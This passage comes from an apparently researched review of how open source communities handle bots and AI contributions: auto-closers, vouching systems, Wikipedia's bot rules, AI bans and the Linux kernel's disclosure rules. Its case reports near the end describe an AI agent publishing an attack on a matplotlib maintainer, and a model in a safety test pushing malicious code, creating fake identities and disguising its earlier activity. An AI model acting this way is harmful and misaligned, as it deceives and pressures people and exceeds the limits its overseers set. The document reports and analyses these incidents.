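- **Suspected AI writing.** The bot reports that a pull request looks AI-generated, without clear criteria.

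A project can combine many such checks. The auto-closer *Anti Slop* (devops-actions, 2026) has 34 configurable rules about things like branch names, descriptions, changed files and the contributor's history. In April 2026, 103 repositories were using it.

The checks for templates and testing test whether a contributor took care. They would have caught many of the pull requests at tldraw, where the contributors almost always ignored the template. But an agent can fill in a form when told to, and as more agents do so, a growing share of the contributors these checks catch will be humans in a hurry.

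Mistakes by stale bots and auto-closers mainly harm the contributor, but what the contributor can do about them depends on the tool.

| | Stale bot | Auto-closer for a missing item | Auto-closer for an unknown sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mistake | Closes work that was waiting for a reviewer | Closes good work with an incomplete form | Closes good work by a newcomer |
| Explanation | No recent activity | What is missing | The account, or the lack of someone to vouch for it |
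| Warning beforehand | Usually | Often none | Often none |
| What the contributor can do | Comment before the deadline | Add the item and try again | Wait, build up a history or find a sponsor |

Automatically closing a pull request with a request for the missing test is in some ways easier on the contributor than using a stale bot, because the contributor gets the message immediately and, as with a coverage report, can act on it. This matters for newcomers, because stale bots disproportionately affect their pull requests.

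*Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggests that stricter treatment of AI contributions can be fair if the project explains what is missing and how to proceed. By that standard, the message at transformers is poor. It lists common reasons for flagging an account, so the contributor has to guess which one applies, and if the reason is the account's age, they can't make it older.

Opportunities for appeal are also uneven. When a bot closes a pull request at Electron, a framework for desktop applications, it posts a message inviting the contributor to resubmit if they think the closure was an error. Resubmitting helps someone who can correct the fault. If the same rule will close the second attempt too, the contributor needs a person to look at it, but an outsider generally can't reopen the pull request to get someone's attention.

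Maintainers hear about only some of the contributions a tool wrongly closes, since many contributors won't complain. Baltes and colleagues therefore recommend that a project measure a tool's error rate on its own contributions before letting the tool close any automatically. The project could have the tool mark suspicious pull requests for a month without closing them, while maintainers review everything without seeing the marks. It would then know how many useful contributions the tool would have rejected.

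### Filtering by sender

The argument for filtering by sender is that code no longer reliably shows how much effort went into it, whereas an account's history takes seconds to check and is harder to produce on demand. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that *vouch*, the tool that can close pull requests from anyone without a sponsor, also lets projects combine their lists of trusted people. A contributor trusted by one project then doesn't have to earn that trust again in the next.

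A project might also lose little code by excluding strangers. Older research by Pinto and co-authors, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that casual contributors were 48.98% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of commits.

How much time a filter saves depends on how fast people can recognise slop. Suppose 90 of 100 pull requests from new accounts are slop and ten are sincere (again, invented numbers). If a maintainer can dismiss each piece of slop in two minutes, blocking all 100 saves three hours and turns away ten newcomers. If each takes half an hour, blocking them saves 45 hours, and many overworked volunteers would turn away ten newcomers to save that much time. Raskin and colleagues' median of six and a half hours to closure doesn't show which estimate is more realistic, because it includes the time before anyone looked at the pull request.

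A filter based on earlier contributions would let through many of the additional pull requests, since recurring contributors sent about 96% of them in Afroz and colleagues' data. Someone determined can also build up a respectable history. A Reddit commenter quoted in the study warned that some people create realistic profiles to attack software from within.

A more serious concern is that projects may lose future regular contributors, all of whom start out as unknown newcomers. The developers of the Zig programming language regard reviewing a first pull request as an investment in a possible future contributor, according to *You can contribute if you* (2026). If a project stops reviewing newcomers' pull requests, the loss may go unnoticed for years because its current maintainers will carry on as before. Afroz and colleagues warn of this danger, but their data end in 2025, too early to show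 whether it happens.

Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* describes how the company, which is behind transformers, considered blocking contributors by account age or number of merged pull requests. The company thought this could be effective but worried about the "high price of excluding" people. In the repository it studied, pull requests classified as AI-generated rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026.

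Reviewers say they prefer to judge newcomers by their behaviour. In the survey of 239 reviewers, 82.4% rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential when they judge a newcomer's AI-written pull request, while 23.4% gave an active GitHub profile that rating. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI work and would not return, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change, and 12.6% would close the pull request if it looked like unedited AI output.

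Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 people in open source had a similar result. About 67% were likely to adopt checks of a contributor's understanding, while only 39% would require a verified identity or a trusted person's endorsement. But 71% favoured closing pull requests without review if they had obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites. These answers may overstate how patient reviewers are in practice, because it is easier to support interviewing newcomers in a survey than to do it for every suspicious pull request.

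Another option is to admit newcomers but restrict their use of AI. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, developers of scientific software discuss barring first-time contributors from submitting AI-written code. One participant cites mypy, a tool for checking Python programs, whose maintainers discourage newcomers from using language models because they want long-term contributors who understand the code. Another prefers to close low-effort pull requests whether or not AI wrote them.

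Restricting newcomers' AI use still allows people who want to learn to contribute, but enforcement depends largely on newcomers being honest about whether they used AI. Few of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed AI use, and rejecting newcomers who admit to it gives others another reason not to disclose it. Judging the effort behind a contribution avoids that problem, but someone has to spend time doing it.

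## The rules communities write for bots and AI contributors

A written rule is good evidence of what a community demands, and often of what has gone wrong there before, but not of whether people comply. From April 2026, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, required contributors to label AI-assisted changes, but only about a tenth of the changes in a release that autumn carried the label. Wikipedia and the kernel both insist that a person answers for automated work. Communities disagree much more about whether AI may write any of it, and whether asking people to disclose AI use is worthwhile.

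### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and anyone who wants to run one on the English edition needs permission first. According to the bot policy as of May 2024, bots can edit much faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. The applicant describes the task precisely, shows that other editors support it, and usually runs a short, supervised trial. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, then accepts or declines the request. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

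| Requirement | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Approval for each task, usually after a trial | Thousands of faulty or unwanted edits before anyone has checked the bot |
| A named operator, who must repair any damage | Other volunteers cleaning up with nobody to contact |
| A separate account, usually with a name ending in "Bot" | People mistaking the bot for a human editor |
| A public description of the task and how often it runs | A bot with approval for one job taking on another |
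| Blocking of bots that lack approval or exceed it | A bot continuing to do damage while its operator is away |

The policy recommends, but does not require, a switch that lets other editors turn a bot off. Blocking is the firmer safeguard, since any administrator may, without prior discussion, block an account that performs automated tasks without approval.

Some of the rules limit noise. Bots may normally make no more than 20 edits a minute, and the website hides approved bots' edits from the standard list of recent changes. A bot's operator must answer questions promptly and politely, and may not do so from the bot's account. If operators follow this rule, it would help newcomers who try to discuss a revert with a bot that cannot reply.

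Wikipedia's bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, because a program can't reliably tell a mistake from a deliberate misspelling, such as one in a quotation. Orthographic Pedant, a bot that sent unrequested typo corrections to projects on GitHub, probably wouldn't have been approved on Wikipedia. The policy makes an exception for bots that undo vandalism, if the community has accepted their error rate. A software project could set the same condition for an auto-closer, but it would first have to measure how often the tool closes good work.

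Wikipedia's approval process lets the community decide whether to accept a bot before it does anything. GitHub has no equivalent step. Its terms of service allow a person to set up a "machine account" for automated tasks and make that person responsible for it, but the projects that receive the account's work have no say in advance. Wikipedia may also treat very fast editing as bot activity even when a person is making the edits, while GitHub treats someone who submits thirty AI-written changes in an afternoon from a personal account as an ordinary contributor.

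### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

The bot policy governs automated editing, but it did not settle what to do about a person who pastes in an article written by a chatbot. In 2023, English Wikipedia's editors considered banning AI and thought a ban too harsh because some of them found the tools useful, but they have since become much stricter.

In August 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a policy that lets them nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion instead of the usual discussion, which can leave an article online for a week. Editors had complained that such articles contained invented references and took a long time to repair. A chatbot can produce an article in a minute, so discussing each one for a week would have favoured the people posting them. Typical grounds for speedy deletion include phrases in which the chatbot addresses its user, which an honest human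 author would have no reason to write.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors went further and prohibited the use of large language models to generate or rewrite article content. People may still use a model to copyedit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. In both cases an editor can compare the result with a human-written original, whereas checking a newly generated article means looking up every claim.

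Wikipedia has added software to help enforce these rules. A filter introduced in December 2025 looks for possible AI-generated text, and another, from September 2026, looks for citations that may have come from AI. Since late September, the English edition's visual editor has shown a warning when someone pastes text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The other language editions got the same warning in October. People can easily evade the warning by removing the hidden data, but it alerts those who don't know the rule just before they would break it.

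### How open source bans differ

On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans. Visitors can suggest additions, so 22 is a minimum. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) writes that most open source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. Neither source shows what share of projects have bans.

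The bans also differ in scope. Servo, a component for displaying web pages, has one of the broadest definitions of AI. Contributions to it "must not include content generated by large language models or other probabilistic tools". The search engine Meilisearch "will not consider any content generated by generative AI tooling" in external contributions, including code, tests, documentation, descriptions and comments. Meilisearch's own team can still use the tools, as tldraw's can.

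Other projects draw the line elsewhere:

- **By degree.** pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, refuses work "created substantially" by AI, which leaves room for minor help.
- **By the process behind the work.** stb, a collection of small programming libraries, rejects even bug reports that somebody has had "reviewed or analyzed by AI".
- **By the maintainers' belief.** QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content".

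QEMU's wording is the easiest to apply because maintainers don't have to prove that a contributor used AI. But it also lets them reject handwritten code that they mistakenly believe came from AI, which the rule evidently isn't meant to exclude. Fyrox, a game engine, also rejects pull requests on suspicion. A ban on AI content that doesn't mention belief or suspicion seems fairer to people who write their own code, but maintainers will still have to act on suspicion because they can rarely prove that AI wrote something.

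Hostility to AI doesn't explain every ban. One of the 22 projects, awesome-claude-skills, is a list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, and its maintainers stopped accepting AI-assisted pull requests because too many were arriving. Meilisearch advertises AI-powered search.

### What Linux asks of contributors

The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code only if a human vouches for it. Every change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the work. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* (version of 5 November 2026) forbids AI agents to add this line because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who signs must have reviewed all the AI-generated code and takes full responsibility for it.

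The same text sets out a procedure for using an AI assistant to find bugs. For anything that isn't trivial, the assistant should:

1. Try to reproduce the problem, and stop if it turns out not to be real.
2. Write a fix, and confirm that it works.
3. State anything that it could not build, test or reproduce.
4. Leave the result for the human to review, since the assistant "must never send anything itself".

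The last step excludes an agent that submits its own bug fixes, even if the fixes are good. The earlier steps move work from the maintainer to the person running the assistant. According to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

A June 2026 version of the kernel's *Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* covers older tools as well as AI. If a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, the contributor should name the tool, identify the parts it affected and describe the testing. If the code came from a few short prompts, the contributor should include them. These disclosure rules don't cover spelling corrections or automatic formatting. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit, and if they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

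Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, individual maintainers may treat AI-assisted work like any other, ask for extra tests, put it behind human work in the queue, or reject it outright. The guidelines are therefore less permissive than they look, because a maintainer could refuse all AI-written patches to one part of the kernel and still comply with them.

### Rules about who may contribute

Communities can also restrict contributors instead of their tools. With *vouch*, the trust system described earlier, a project can close pull requests from anyone who hasn't been endorsed by someone it trusts, whether or not they used AI. In 2026 GitHub also introduced limits on who may open pull requests and how many they may open. These rules are much easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because a website can check an account's permissions or count its open pull requests but can't detect how someone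 wrote a file.

A limit on how many pull requests each newcomer can have open also lets newcomers contribute, and it would hardly affect a careful newcomer with one bug fix. In the earlier illustration of reviewers' time as a shared resource, one contributor's ten generated pull requests took five hours to review. With a limit of two, no more than an hour of that work could be waiting at any time, and the contributor would have a reason to send the best two first.

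Rules about contributors can also exclude people who don't use AI. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum where developers present their projects, banned projects that rely on AI, were built by it or are designed for it. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that they also required projects to be at least a year old, with an existing community and about three or more contributors. One developer had maintained a package for nine years without using AI, but it no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to it.

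The forum's moderators also permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception. They linked this rule to an estimate that they would otherwise receive 20 such messages a day. The ban saves them time, but it also means that they will seldom hear about their mistakes. The forum is for announcing projects rather than reviewing code, and excluding a project there doesn't stop anyone from working on it. Still, the forum's rules show how a defence against AI can end up measuring popularity instead.

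### The arguments for bans and for judging the work

People defend bans on three main grounds, and the argument from quality answers only one of them well.

The first concern is copyright. A model might reproduce somebody else's code, which the project would then have no right to distribute. The Veloren game project therefore presumes that AI-generated content is "tainted". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, the NetBSD operating system project uses the same argument. The other worry is that AI-generated code may have no copyright owner. That would be a problem for licences such as the Linux kernel's GPL, which rely on copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code.

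LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, overstates the second worry. It argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel AI wrote, it will become impossible to claim copyright in the United States, and companies will be able to ignore the GPL. But the US Copyright Office guidance it quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a partly AI-generated work, and the kernel contains decades of human writing. It could become harder to prove who wrote a particular recent file, but the kernel's AI label would not have helped much, since it applied to whole changes, not particular lines, and most changes didn't have one.

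Testing a patch doesn't show whether the model copied it from copyrighted code, because copied code can work perfectly. A human signature doesn't settle the question either, because a contributor can honestly certify that they have the right to submit the code without knowing that the model reproduced it from somewhere else. A project that is very averse to legal risk therefore has a reason to ban AI code even when the code is good, though the ban protects the project only if people follow it.

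The second argument for a ban is that it saves review time, because a maintainer can close a pull request without debating its merits. It doesn't necessarily reduce the number of pull requests that arrive. Breaking the project's AI policy was the most common reason maintainers gave in Raskin and colleagues' sample of slop, and some of those contributors had presumably never read the policy. As models improve, a ban also turns away more useful work along with the slop.

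The third argument is that reviewing a newcomer's first patch is an investment in a future contributor. Zig's developers hold this view, and their rule is "No LLMs for patches / pull requests". On this view, a mediocre human patch is better than a flawless AI-written one, because the person who submitted the AI-written patch may have learned nothing about the project. The argument is weaker if newcomers are unlikely to come back.

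Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is the best-known opponent of such bans. He rejects "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'" and thinks what matters is whether developers understand what they are doing, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). He suggested sarcastically that developers should also have to give up compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, to prove they understand their own software.

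The comparison with compilers helps rebut the idea that using a tool shows incompetence, but it is weaker as an argument about review. Maintainers read what the programmer wrote and trust the compiler with the rest, so a compiler doesn't give them more to read, whereas an AI assistant produces text that they have to check. Servo's phrase "probabilistic tools" points to another difference, since a compiler follows fixed rules and a language model can give a different answer each time.

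Torvalds's position may also suit the kernel better than a small volunteer project. The kernel has introduced an AI reviewer called Sashiko. Posch reports that its developers have secured a budget for using Meta's models and run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. A project with two volunteers and no budget can agree with Torvalds and still be unable to review what it receives.

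### Whether disclosure can be enforced

The Linux kernel's AI label is the best-documented attempt at mandatory disclosure, and it lasted about half a year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts that the kernel developer Sasha Levin promised to document the policy but did not commit to enforcing it. The policy arrived with Linux 7.0 in April 2026 and required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. The documentation warned that omitting it might "impede the acceptance of your work".

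By July, maintainers were arguing about whether to keep the "Assisted-by" requirement. In a message to the kernel mailing list, Pinchart (2026) quotes Jeff Layton's proposal to remove it. Layton argued that not everyone followed the requirement, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. The maintainers first tried a smaller change. By September, the tag requested in the kernel documentation was just "Assisted-by: LLM", which addressed the advertising but not the other two complaints.

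In October, Levin himself proposed dropping the line. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, though people believed AI use was much more widespread. The requirement was gone from the documentation by 5 November. The general guidelines still ask contributors to be open about their tools, but without a standard label.

The 10% counts only changes that maintainers accepted, and nobody knows how many of the others involved AI, so it is not quite a compliance rate. It also misses some people who complied. In a patch to simplify the label, Corbet (2026) mentions at least one maintainer who was deleting the lines before adding changes to the kernel.

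Even so, when contributors use a label this rarely, a reviewer who doesn't know how common AI use is learns almost nothing from a missing label. Suppose contributors used AI for 60 of every 100 changes and labelled ten of those 60. Of the 90 changes without a label, 50 would be AI-assisted, or 56%. If they had used AI for only 12 of the 100 and still labelled ten, two of the 90 would be AI-assisted, or 2%. The presence of a label is still informative, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, defended the rule on those grounds in July. In a message quoted by Koolstra (2026), he says that all he wants is the "signal" that someone used AI, and that the project should get people to follow the rule, but by October he supported removing it.

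Corbet, who looks after the kernel's documentation, thought ignorance of the rule was one of the biggest reasons people left out the label. A timely reminder, like Wikipedia's warning about pasted text, could help with that. The kernel already had a script that checked patches for common mistakes and recognized the label, but plenty of people evidently still left it out.

Deliberately hiding AI use is the harder problem. Vlastimil Babka (2026), a kernel developer, argued on the mailing list that nobody can enforce the disclosure rule, because a contributor can deny using AI and a maintainer has no definite proof. He believed this had already happened in the kernel's memory management subsystem, but could not prove it. He added that the rule then penalises people who disclose, "so obviously they won't".

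The kernel's guidelines support Babka's point about penalties. They allow maintainers to review disclosed AI work after human work, or to reject it. A contributor who doesn't disclose AI use faces consequences only if somebody finds out. Field evidence that disclosure can lower acceptance also supports his point. Pinchart answered that hiding AI use lowers trust, but the person who hides it bears little of that loss.

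More people might comply with a milder rule. Kubernetes, which manages software running on many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids crediting AI in the permanent record of changes, according to another July 2026 message on the kernel's list. Reviewers get the information when it is useful, and the contribution isn't permanently labelled. Kernel maintainers discussed a similar approach, and LPAR quotes a report that they want the disclosure in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a label that records what the AI did, such as design, code or tests. That would at least answer Layton's question about purpose, since a reviewer might worry about AI-written code but not AI-written tests.

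If communities keep disclosure out of the permanent record, people who find a serious defect three years later won't easily be able to check whether AI-assisted changes were more likely to cause such defects. Researchers will also lose one of the traces they use to find AI-assisted work, so the contributions counted as "human" in future merge rates will include even more AI code.

### Whom disclosure exposes

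A disclosure rule affects people differently depending on how well the project knows them. A stranger probably has the most to gain from concealment. They also have little to lose, because they can leave or open another account. A long-standing contributor gains less from concealment and risks a reputation built over years.

Community members of GZDoom, a modern version of the engine behind the 1993 game Doom, found that one of its leading developers, Christoph Oelckers, had used AI-generated patches without disclosing it. He told his critics that they could fork the project, meaning start their own version from a copy of the code. Tom's Hardware reports that the overwhelming majority of contributors left for a fork called UZDoom, and concludes that most developers object less to AI than to dishonesty about it. One dispute can't establish that, and some of the people who left may have disliked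 his leadership for other reasons. But it does show that a rule aimed only at outsiders would miss some of the concealment that people care about most.

These rules can also affect people who write in a second language. Meilisearch's ban covers descriptions and comments, so contributors would break it if they wrote all their code by hand but had a chatbot translate the explanation. The kernel's guidelines are less strict, asking contributors to disclose a translated description but not corrections to spelling and grammar. The moderators of r/opensource said they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts and told people who don't speak English to find another community, though a fellow moderator publicly objected to that rule. Wikipedia's editors have banned most AI writing but still allow machine translation of articles from other editions.

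Instead of the label, Babka proposed letting maintainers use their own judgement and give low priority to anything that looks like slop, without fear of the consequences. This no longer penalises honesty, since maintainers react to the work rather than to a disclosure. But someone whose English sounds like a chatbot's, or whose first patch is clumsy, can wait indefinitely for a review without learning that a maintainer suspected them.

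## Case reports of AI agents in open source projects

In February 2026, an AI agent sent a pull request to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The project already required a human to be involved in new code. A maintainer closed the pull request, and the agent published a personal attack on him. In July, an AI model under test tried to get malicious code into a real project and invented people to support it. The research on stale bots and dependency bots contains no similar cases. Maintainers of other projects have found AI contributions useful, mostly where they could deal with a responsible person or ran the agents themselves.

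### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib through the account crabby-rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through online accounts with little supervision. The pull request offered a small performance improvement in answer to an issue labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed it. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

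In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the pull request. The first was the project's rule about human involvement, which is meant to spare volunteers' time. The second was that he had prepared the issue as an exercise for beginners, who learn nothing from it if an agent solves it. Writing up the issue had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

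Both reasons concern the contributor rather than the code, so the accusation of prejudice had some basis. But the aim was to train a person, and an agent can't take a person's place in that. Refusing good code because a machine wrote it would be harder to defend if the only aim had been to make charts draw faster. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected it from anyone, though a human beginner might have learned something from the rejection.

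The agent did not hide that it was an agent, and Shambaugh had recognised it as one before the attack appeared. He couldn't find out who ran it. Wikipedia's requirement of a named operator would have helped him, but most of the disclosure rules described earlier would not, since they cover only whether AI was involved.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and write a blog about its work. They switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they didn't order the attack or read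 it before it appeared. After the agent told them about the angry reaction, they advised it to act more professionally. They left it running for six more days and didn't explain why.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

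Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. He found that the account had been active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that a machine ran the account, but the operator could still have told it to attack, because they could send it messages the whole time. To argue that the agent acted without direction, Shambaugh has to rely partly on the word of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their role. The agent also published an apology and attacked nobody else, which he thinks a human troll would be unlikely to do.

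Even if the operator's account is true, it is a poor defence, because they had set up an agent that argued with strangers under its own name and had told it not to check with them first.

The attack did not get the code merged, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked directly to its post. His estimate is informal, and some of those commenters may just have believed that projects should judge code on its merits. The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the people responsible had reputations to protect. There was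 nobody to hold to account for the agent's attack, and he wants rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators liable.

He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He had also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

### A safety test that reached a real project

The second case had an identifiable operator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI disclosed the case in August. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

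In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open source project whose developers were not part of the exercise. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the pull request, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), it also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer rejected the code.

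AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert. It contacted the people affected, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and began arranging an outside review. It found no evidence of real-world harm, although a maintainer had to spend time fending off fake personas. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result, by a narrow margin.

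The incident happened under unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its tests at the time, and that the safeguards used on publicly released models were off. The instructions also mistakenly told the model that the intended solution was off limits. This mistake can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because according to AISI it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

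Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. One possible excuse was that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, as it had claimed during the run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation without any connection to the internet. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it went ahead in every replay. When the notes also told it explicitly not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. (Constantin's article opens by saying that the model kept attacking after being told its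 targets were real, which describes these replays and not the events of July.)

Järviniemi and colleagues found this mismatch between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, perhaps partly because it more often noted that it might be taking a test. Asking an agent whether it would do something harmful is therefore a poor way for maintainers to predict what it will do in the middle of a difficult task.

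Some of the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were very weak. It often inferred this because the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human developers keep such a file. An agent can therefore mistake a human maintainer who uses AI for a machine.

### AI contributions at SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza has had a much better experience with SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, the text windows where people type commands. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way.

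De Icaza was not impressed at first. In other people's copies of his project, he found superficial AI-written patches. One person's agent had tried to fix every open issue at once, but that person never submitted the fixes, and de Icaza thought none were worth merging. He also came across people he calls "promptsplainers", who paste a reviewer's objections into a chatbot and paste back whatever it produces.

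Over the past year, the fixes have become roughly right. People who once only reported a bug now often send a detailed attempt at a fix. He is grateful for these attempts even when the code needs work, because he learns from each one about a problem that a real user cared about.

His routine puts AI on the maintainer's side too:

1. Before reading a patch line by line, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it.
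2. He uses their findings to tell the contributor what to change, including problems with the overall design.
3. If the contributor disappears and the bug is important, he finishes the work himself.

He pays for these reviews because casual contributors may not be able to afford the best models. The last step also lets the project keep a useful fix even if its author never replies, which a stale bot can't do.

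The 80% figure is one maintainer's estimate, and he gives no merge rate or count of hours saved. Most of his contributors use the library and want a particular problem solved, rather than merged pull requests for a CV. He admits that this kind of reviewing would be hard to scale up where a few maintainers are already overstretched.

As a contributor, he sent a small, tested bug fix to Godot, a game engine, and disclosed how he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 similar improvements in its own copy of Godot, and AI has made it easy to keep them there. His experience is an example of Vlastimil Babka's complaint that disclosure rules penalise honesty. It also suggests that a project can lose good fixes without noticing, though Godot's reviewers might answer that they can't give every contributor the benefit of the doubt they would give an experienced one.

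### Maintainers who run their own agents

Other projects have decided that any agent writing their code should be their own. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. Vercel set up agents with separate jobs, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and reviewing the fix. A human then decides whether to merge.

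Four weeks later, Vercel reported that these agents wrote 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70–80% of issues. The first figure leaves out the agents' pull requests that the team rejected, so it doesn't give their merge rate. The second doesn't measure how many problems were solved, since a stale bot with a short enough time limit could also close most of a project's issues.

Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, said that when an agent with a carefully tuned prompt has a good record on one type of bug, "we develop trust in that particular agent configuration". This is direct evidence that such trust exists in at least one team, whereas repository records couldn't separate it from selection. But the team wrote the prompt and can change it, so it may not trust the same model when a stranger runs it. Grammel advises projects to consider running their own agents and "not necessarily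 trusting the community".

Astro, a framework for building websites, uses agents to reproduce reported bugs. Before a maintainer looks at a bug, the agents also ask the person who reported it to confirm that a proposed fix works. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, said that for five years issues had come in faster than the team could handle them, and that this had changed within six months.

Schott's newer project, Flue, goes further and closes every outside pull request automatically, as tldraw does. It turns bug reports and proposed fixes into issues, and feature requests into discussions, which keeps the contributor's information but not the code. The policy saves reviewers from checking a stranger's AI output, but it also removes the usual way for newcomers to show they can do the work. Schott says the team is still trying to work out how to bring people in.

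### What fifteen maintainers said at EuroPython

Fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects discussed AI for more than two hours at the EuroPython conference in 2026. Wasser (2026) reports in *When the Human Disappears* that the discussion kept returning to the loss of human contact, although the organisers, from the scientific software group pyOpenSci, had expected to hear about review time.

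Many of the maintainers enjoy helping someone turn a first bug fix into a finished contribution, which is part of why they keep volunteering. They lose this enjoyment when an agent sends the fix, even if the code is perfect, or when a contributor relies so heavily on AI that the two never speak. Some people in the group had embraced the tools, while others refused to use them. Wasser mentions that some had left the technology industry because of the strain.

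One maintainer pressed a contributor they suspected of being an agent and learned that the contributor was a person. Another remade small fixes that bots had proposed, to avoid crediting an agent. This takes more time than merging and would appear in repository records as a rejected pull request followed by a human one, much like the two-line deletion at crewAI.

Participants also described people who open many pull requests on famous projects to improve their profiles. Wasser had recently banned what was clearly an agent from a project she maintains, after it posted pointless reviews and dozens of pull requests within hours, the latter for issues that nobody had yet assessed. She had also heard of agents that build a good reputation before their owners use them for harm, but gave no specific case.

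This pilot for a larger study had more people and a looser format than the organisers plan to use later. In a group, one person's moving story can lead others to tell similar ones, and people who travel to a conference may value personal contact more than most. The participants still identified a drawback that studies of merge rates and review times leave out. De Icaza would probably accept it more readily, since he sees a person behind nearly every AI patch he gets. The EuroPython group worried more about contributors who give them no person to talk to.

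### What agents did that older bots did not

| Case | Who ran the AI | Had the project agreed? | What the project knew | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | An anonymous individual | No | That it was an agent, but not whose | Nobody at first, then the operator, anonymously |
| AISI's test | A public institute | No | Nothing, as the model posed as several people | The institute |
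| SwiftTerm | Mostly users of the library | Yes | Often that AI was involved | The contributor, and de Icaza for what he merges |
| Vercel's AI SDK | The maintainers | Yes | Everything it chose to set up | The maintainers |

The agents were uninvited in the two cases that went badly, but not in the two that went well. This fits the earlier suggestion that people are more patient with automation they control, but the evidence is weak because the agents did very different jobs and the favorable reports come from people who designed the arrangements they describe.

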